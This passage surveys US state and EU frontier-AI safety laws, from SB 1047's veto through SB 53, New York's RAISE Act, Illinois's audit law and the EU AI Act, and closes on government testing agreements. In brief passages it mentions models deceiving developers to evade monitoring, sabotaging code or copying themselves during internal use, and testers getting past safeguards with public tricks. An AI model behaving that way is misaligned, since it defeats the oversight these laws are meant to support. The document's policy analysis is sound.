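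In August Wiener eliminated the division. The Government Operations Agency took over compute thresholds, rules for auditors and safety guidance. The board grew to nine members, with experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. It was to approve or reject the agency's rules and guidance, but it could not investigate or fine developers or block releases.

Developers had to "consider" the agency's guidance but no longer had to follow it. Ignoring sensible advice could still have hurt a company in court, since it might suggest a lack of reasonable care. Annual audits would have started two years sooner, but auditors lost their power to block a release, so a developer could release its model after a critical audit and argue with the Attorney General later.

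## The dispute over SB 1047 and its veto

The Senate approved SB 1047 32–1 in May 2024, the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day. Overriding Governor Newsom's veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. The 30 votes in the Senate exceeded the 27 needed there, according to the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), but the 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed. The legislature did not override the veto.

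### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter in its favor.

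Opponents of SB 1047 included the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, the startup incubator Y Combinator, and most of the industry's trade associations. Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats. Eight of California's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes in a follow-up letter but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

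### What the AI companies wanted

Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as quoted in CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Meta's Rob Sherman complained to Senator Wiener that the bill required tests for which no benchmarks existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered any model from his company xAI that crossed the thresholds.

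OpenAI (2024) argued in an August 21 letter that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing rules about weapons of mass destruction, but not to the safety plans, tests or audits themselves.

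In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators accepted all its amendments. It mainly asked that the state not enforce safety standards before harm occurred unless a catastrophe was imminent. Under its amendments, developers would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and describe it truthfully, but the state would not judge the plan's contents. If a catastrophe followed, a poor plan would count against the developer in court. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to set standards. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

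This approach depends on damages, which deter too little when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs.

| Anthropic's request | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes |
| Remove criminal penalties | Yes |
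| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly; large fines required harm or imminent danger, but the state could still seek an injunction for any violation |
| Let the state raise the compute threshold, but not lower it | No |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
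| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | No |
| Delete the open-ended category of critical harm | No |

On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain of this and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) called compliance feasible but worried that auditors would have to judge vague duties such as reasonable care.

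Anthropic criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier effort when it endorsed SB 53 a year later. That phrase describes the final SB 1047 poorly, since the bill left most details of the safety plan to the developer, as Amodei's own letter had pointed out.

### Open-weight models

Much of the opposition came from people who build or use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing their models for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the worry that this would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own models. Mozilla (2024) joined two open-source AI groups, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, in writing to Wiener about the risks.

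The final bill did not ban open-weight releases, and its shutdown rule did not apply to downloaded copies. The critics had a stronger case on liability, because the developer of a covered model would have remained responsible for many cheap modifications made by others. The bill would probably have delayed or prevented some releases, especially when tests showed that a model became dangerous without its safeguards, and its supporters would have considered that a success.

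Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told CalMatters that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The bill failed, and by 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese anyway, though passing it might have sped up that change.

### Liability for other people's misuse

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared a frontier developer to an engine maker that had to guarantee nobody would ever build a dangerous car around its engine, and that would be "automatically liable" if someone did.

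The final bill contained no such guarantee and no automatic liability. The state would have had to show that the developer had violated the bill, for example by failing to take reasonable care. The Chamber also asked whether a release could ever be reasonable if some risk remained. It could, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risk.

The Chamber's better example was a stranger who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the developer never used. The bill deliberately left open the possibility that the original developer could be liable for not guarding against this, unless the fine-tuning was very extensive. Anthropic defended the idea by noting that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse. This argument is strongest when the developer keeps control of the weights.

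### Models or uses

Another objection was that the bill regulated the technology instead of what people did with it. The tech trade association NetChoice (2024) and other groups argued in a joint letter that laws could hold "bad actors directly responsible".

Laws that regulate how AI is used work well when the user is an identifiable business, such as an employer screening job applicants. They do much less to deter someone planning a biological attack, who already faces severe criminal penalties and may not expect to survive. The developer can test a model for that danger and add safeguards before release. California could also regulate both uses and developers, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto.

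As critics noted, SB 1047 would have required a plan, tests and audits even for a harmless model above its thresholds. But a developer cannot know that such a model is harmless without testing it.

### Small models that are dangerous

The Chamber called the compute threshold both too broad and too narrow, since a cheaper model could cause the same harm. This is the strongest objection to the final text. Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. Mowshowitz expected that by 2027 the $100 million test would determine which models the bill covered, and only a new law could have lowered that figure. Improvements in training since then have widened this gap in coverage.

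The natural remedy would have been to cover more models and give small developers lighter duties. Few of the bill's opponents asked for that, and the Chamber also argued that the bill would burden small companies.

### Speculative harms

NetChoice and its allies called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. A representative of another trade association compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*.

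No such attack had happened by August 2024. But a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to rely on forecasts, and some were specific. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that serious misuse in biology and hacking might be possible in one to three years. About 18 months later, it had a model so good at hacking that the company delayed its general release for months. That does not prove the bill would have prevented a disaster, but the danger was much less far-fetched than the science-fiction comparison suggested.

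### Congress or California

OpenAI argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. The expertise argument has some force, because California would have had to hire specialists whom federal agencies and the companies also wanted. The bill reduced this problem by requiring developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. It also did not apply where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

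Wiener said he had no confidence that Congress would act, and Amodei told Newsom he was concerned that it would not act in time. OpenAI's letter endorsed three federal bills, which would have backed the AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none required a developer to test a model. Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by December 2026, so Wiener and Amodei were right about the timing.

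### Company pledges

The Chamber cited the White House commitments as a reason to reject the bill. A coalition letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) did the same and said its members could support "something similar" in California through an executive order or a bill the following year.

Wiener answered in hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. Amodei noted that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety plan. Later events also count against relying on pledges. The audit by Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the signatories had promised. Both the Chamber and OpenAI had cited Biden's executive order as evidence of federal action, but President Trump revoked it less than four months after the veto.

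The pledges also weakened some of the industry's other arguments. Meta said no benchmarks existed for the required tests, but a year earlier it had promised the White House it would test its models for national security risks.

Supporters sometimes overstated what the bill would do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told CalMatters that the bill would have prevented or exposed an unapproved test of an OpenAI model in India in 2022. That model was almost certainly below the bill's compute threshold, so only its whistleblower protection could have applied, and only if an employee had good reason to fear a critical harm.

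### False claims about jail, startups and relocation

Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, claiming that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". CalMatters traced the claim to a perjury clause that Wiener later removed. The clause punished lying to the state, not failing to foresee misuse.

Opponents also said the bill would regulate small startups, but its spending thresholds excluded them. The bill could still have affected startups indirectly if they lost access to large open-weight models.

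Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them, because the bill applied to developers doing business in California wherever they were based. The second warning was more plausible. Her letter, posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), cited Meta's decision that July not to release a new Llama model in the European Union. But withholding a model from California would have meant giving up one of the world's largest markets.

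### How the question moved the polls

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on how the question described the bill.

| Who paid for the poll | Whom it surveyed | What the question emphasized | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, late August | Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a company had not taken appropriate precautions | 66% to 74% support, allowing for sampling error |
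| Economic Security Project (YouGov) | US registered voters | Tests before release and reasonable safeguards, with blackouts and biological weapons as examples | 78% support |
| Center for AI Safety (David Binder Research) | Californians | Nearly the same wording | 77% support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | The Chamber's own sample | A new regulator, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and companies leaving the state | 28% support, 46% opposed, 26% neutral |

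The Chamber's wording was the least accurate. The final bill created no new regulator with power over how companies built models, and it did not cover small startups. The supporters' questions described the duties fairly but left out compliance costs and the possible effect on open-weight models. None of the questions gave both sides' arguments.

The polls are good evidence that most people like the idea of requiring safety tests for very powerful AI, but they are little evidence of what voters would have thought of this bill after hearing the arguments. The Institute's own polls found support of about 59% in July and 70% in late August, but both the public debate and the bill were changing over those weeks.

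### Newsom's veto message

At a symposium in May, Newsom had warned lawmakers against overregulating and told them not to "chase a shiny object". In his veto message of September 29, published by the California State Senate, he expressed more sympathy for the bill's aims than that remark suggested.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

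Meeting the first objection would require a law that covers some smaller models, while meeting the second would require one that sorts AI systems by how people use them. Sorting by use would have missed much of what the bill was meant to prevent, because a public chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent, for example, is not being used in a high-risk setting in any ordinary sense.

Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means tracking how quickly dangerous abilities develop. The tests and incident reports required by the bill would have supplied some of the evidence for such an analysis. He also called for adaptable rules, without mentioning that the bill would have let the state update the compute threshold every year. He said the Board of Frontier Models would "oversee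 the development" of models, but it would not have supervised developers.

In his veto message, Newsom rejected two of the industry's main arguments. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He did not mention open-weight models or developers' liability, which had been central complaints of Meta and the Chamber.

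In his veto message, Newsom implied that he would sign a law that required safety protocols, set clear and enforceable penalties, and chose its targets based on evidence about risk. He gave no opinion on reasonable care, annual audits or the ban on dangerous releases, so legislators could not tell whether he would accept those provisions in a bill with a better threshold. He asked a group of experts to recommend an approach, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which has no release ban or audits but uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore probably did not decide the veto. In 2026, Newsom returned to some of the measures he had rejected.

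## Laws of 2025 that make developers publish and follow their own safety plans

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions on June 17, 2025. The group took no position on any bill, but SB 53 follows much of its advice, and New York and Illinois later copied most of SB 53.

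### Evidence before prescription

Lawmakers who act on thin evidence about a danger may require useless precautions, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late to prevent irreversible harm. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies publish their safety practices, report accidents and let employees speak up. Legislatures would then know more when deciding whether to require particular precautions.

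The group drew on cases in which companies had known about a danger and played it down. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The group found AI developers secretive, though it did not accuse them of the same conduct. Major developers scored an average of 31% on a 2024 transparency index for disclosing how they reduced risks.

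The group also praised building codes, which set exact figures such as a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches. Builders arrived at those figures through long trial and error, and AI developers have no comparable experience. The group's case is therefore mostly about what to do first. It gets weaker as evidence accumulates, and some evidence already existed by June 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

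Bommasani and colleagues, who called their approach "trust but verify," wrote that disclosure alone is often not enough. They recommended outside evaluations and legal protection for independent researchers who test companies' models. SB 53 adopted their ideas on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, but it does not protect outside researchers. Legislators also removed the annual audits that an earlier draft had planned from 2030. Under that draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary of each audit within 30 days.

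### Two tiers of developer

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The law's full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

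Revenue is only a rough guide to what a company can afford, so some companies fall into odd tiers. A startup that raises $2 billion from investors and spends half of it on a training run is in the lower tier if its revenue the year before was only $100 million. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company is in the upper tier, because its parent's revenue counts.

The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But a company is a frontier developer only if it used that much compute itself, so a company that spends a few million dollars adapting someone else's open-weight frontier model has no duties under the law.

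Developers in the lower tier must publish basic facts about each frontier model, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. They also may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General can't use it to fine a smaller company that ignores these duties.

### What the safety framework must cover

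Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking whether a model has reached them
- choosing safeguards in light of those checks
- reviewing the checks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
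- having outsiders assess the risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight

SB 53 requires developers to describe their protections, whereas SB 1047 would have required those protections to meet a standard of reasonable care. A company that seldom uses outside testers can therefore probably satisfy the fifth item by explaining when it uses them.

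The company must then follow its framework. If the framework promises filters on any model that gives novices real help with biological weapons, releasing such a model without those filters would violate the law.

The company can also change the promise, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not explicitly require it to publish before the change takes effect. Read literally, this lets a company drop the filters from its framework, release the model the next day and announce the change weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that leaving the old framework online in the meantime misled the public about what the company was doing.

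### Reports on each model and on internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and give the public a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The system cards that many companies already publish can serve as the report.

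This rule closes a gap in the voluntary commitments. SB 53 exempts models shared mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them, but it has no exception for experimental products. A large developer that documented a frontier model's safety only weeks after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would therefore be breaking the law.

A company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it, so it does not have to publish a report on it. Internal use can still be dangerous because a model that writes much of a company's software might sabotage it or copy itself elsewhere. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that has done none has nothing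 to summarize, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

Under SB 53, companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted safety plan, but SB 53 has no such clause.

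### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

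If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, SB 1047 would have given the company 72 hours to report the theft, provided the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires no incident report until someone is hurt, and by then the thieves may have used the model for months. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that regulators would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Avoiding trivial reports is a good reason to exclude minor software faults but a poor reason to exclude stolen weights.

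Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may never learn which company had an accident.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

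Engineers who work on a model but have no safety role get less protection. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, but a developer may build a dangerous model without breaking any law. SB 1047 would have covered these engineers, along with contractors and unpaid advisers.

### New York passes a stricter law, then replaces it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The text it passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model, even for its own use, if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state could seek injunctions and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for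 later ones.

The original RAISE Act also covered some small models that companies train to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation. A distilled model counted if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. SB 1047 and SB 53 have no equivalent clause.

These rules never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to lower the penalties and change its scope (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

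The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes most of its text from SB 53, often word for word. It drops the ban on dangerous deployments, the injunctions and the clause on distillation. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It has no whistleblower protections.

The New York law is stricter than California's in other ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and they need the state's agreement to put internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months.

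New York also creates an office to carry out the law, inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, so it can ask companies for more information without new legislation. The clause granting this power does not clearly let the office require particular precautions. Large developers pay the office's costs.

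A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing agency, the office has no grounds under the law to turn down a company that files a complete statement and pays its share. A company that doesn't file faces an extra fine of $1,000 a day.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the act takes its thresholds for models and developers from California, and its 72-hour deadline and maximum fines from New York. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, the first such requirement in any state. The audits and the duty to have a safety framework both start in 2028.

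The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, let auditors see unredacted documents and barred the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay for the audit but could not make payment depend on the result. The developer could also require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their notes.

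Auditors will mostly check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. An audit can catch a company that skips a test it promised, but a company that promised very little could pass easily. New York may follow Illinois. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would have outsiders verify compliance.

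### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, began to apply to general-purpose models on August 2, 2025. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act, although it is not a frontier model under SB 53.

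A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk and can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

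Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. That fairly describes the Act's documentation requirements, but Article 55 also imposes a duty to mitigate risk. Because that duty comes from the Act itself, a company can't reduce it by promising less in its own plan.

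The Act does not say how much testing or mitigation is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation and published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires a framework much like California's, but also requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and bars them from going ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They must always consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also send a report on each model, normally before release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Independent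 evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Signatories must report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

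The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, a short time to open and finish an investigation.

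| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Models above 10^26 operations; full duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Models above 10^25 operations, by presumption; others the Commission designates |
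| **Duty** | Write and follow a safety plan; take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on each model; report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a detailed safety plan; report on each model; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents without undue delay |
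| **Verification** | Annual independent audit; unredacted plan available to the Attorney General | The company's own reports; whistleblowers | The company's own reports, to an office that can require more of them | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| **Penalty** | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or imminent danger; damages; injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

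### Whether a weak plan is enough

The main criticism of SB 53 and the laws modeled on it is that a company can write a weak plan and fully comply with it. Suppose one developer promises that 20 biologists will try to misuse every new model before release, while another promises "appropriate testing". Both then release a model after a single afternoon of tests. The first has clearly violated SB 53, but the second can argue that an afternoon was appropriate. A lawyer would advise either company to use the second wording. Coglianese and Lazer found the same incentive to write vague plans in other laws that enforce whatever plan a company writes.

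SB 53 sets some limits on how vague a framework can be. A company can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document", and capability thresholds are one of the topics a framework must cover. But a company could cover that topic by setting a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it.

Defenders of these laws expect them to work partly through publicity. Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure and outside verification together to start a "race to the top", because customers and journalists could see which companies lagged behind. The twelve frameworks scored in 2025 were already public, yet their median score was only about 18%, which is some evidence that publication alone does not start such a race. Most of the frameworks were fairly new, though, and their writers may still learn from one another.

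The law firm Akerman likens Illinois's approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Securities law also requires public companies to have outside auditors for their accounts, and it lets investors sue if they lose money because of a false statement. California's SB 53 requires no audit, and only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

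The duty not to mislead is a stronger defense. If a large developer's tests show that a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, the company can't state in a published summary that the tests found little risk. It also can't claim to have followed its framework when it knows it did not. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, even if they turn out to be wrong. The duty makes hiding a bad result much riskier, but a company can still avoid learning about a danger by running few tests.

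SB 53 therefore has the most effect on companies that had no safety plan, ignored their plan or quietly abandoned it, and does much less to improve a poor plan. Its sponsors described the duties as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They meant to reassure legislators about the cost, but their description also implies that careful companies had little to change.

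Lawmakers could keep company-written plans but let a regulator reject weak ones and send them back. None of the three states does this. The AI Act comes closest, because the Commission can find that a developer has not done enough to mitigate a risk, regardless of what the developer's framework contains.

### A $1 million fine and the cost of training

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models, and the bill's sponsors said "hundreds of millions or billions". SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.5% of the cost of a $200 million training run and 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion run. A company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model with $200 million of training compute could have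 reached $20 million, though only after harm or imminent danger.

A fine of this size is probably enough to make developers publish documents, since writing a transparency report costs far less than $1 million, especially for a company that already produces system cards. But the fine is much too small to make a company carry out an expensive precaution. Skipping a $20 million security test would cost more than running it only if the state proved more than 20 violations and imposed the maximum fine for each. If the state caught only one violation in ten, the company would have to commit more than 200.

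The cap applies to each violation, so the total could be higher, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company skips the same promised test on three models, that looks like three violations. If it skips 30 promised tests on one model, a court might find 30 violations or a single failure to follow the framework.

A violation could cost a company more in private lawsuits than in fines. SB 53 leaves existing legal rights in place, so people injured by a model could use the developer's failure to follow its own safety plan as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit. Damages could be hundreds of times the fine, but the company would pay them only after a serious accident had caused harm.

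The state also has limited means to look for violations. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the Senate floor analysis. Two maximum fines would cover that amount. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services.

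## Contracts as a source of safety duties

State laws leave most of a safety plan's contents to the developer, but a government that buys or tests AI models can make particular precautions a condition of signing an agreement. The federal government has mostly used such agreements to get its testers early access to models. Its biggest dispute over contract terms was with Anthropic in 2026, when the company wanted to keep restrictions on how the military used its model and the Pentagon wanted to remove them.

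### What a contract adds to a promise

Unlike a broken pledge, a broken contract can lead to a claim for damages, but these usually cover only the customer's own losses.

Suppose an agency pays $20 million for access to a model, and the contract requires the developer to test whether the model can help make biological weapons. The developer skips the test, which would have cost $2 million, and someone later uses the public version of the model to plan an attack. The agency could probably recover little more than the value of the missing test, because the attack harmed other people. The contract could set a larger payment for a breach in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish the developer rather than estimate the loss.

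Federal law has a stronger remedy for false bills. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits one owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. An employee who knew that the developer had billed for a test it never ran could sue, although the government can ask a court to dismiss the case. The case would be weak if the agency had known the test was never run and paid anyway.

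A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and outsiders often can't read its terms. Either side can decline to renew, and the government can end most of its contracts early for its own convenience. Still, one purchasing decision can affect many companies. A standard federal clause forbids contractors to supply or use banned products while performing a contract, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

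### Testing agreements with the government

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on testing and reducing risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). They resemble contracts, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would have no legal liability to the government under its memorandum.

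The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In most cases, publicly known tricks got around the safeguards the American testers examined. The institutes published this result in November, after Anthropic had released the model. In a 2025 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

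Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards under the new agreements. This helps testers because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain the information needed to make them. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from the model after breaking the safeguards or stealing the weights.

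If CAISI found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and warn other agencies. The developer would have strong reasons to listen, since ignoring the warning would look terrible in court after an attack. But CAISI could not order the developer to delay the release, even under the voluntary reviews in Executive Order 14409.

### Rules for buying AI

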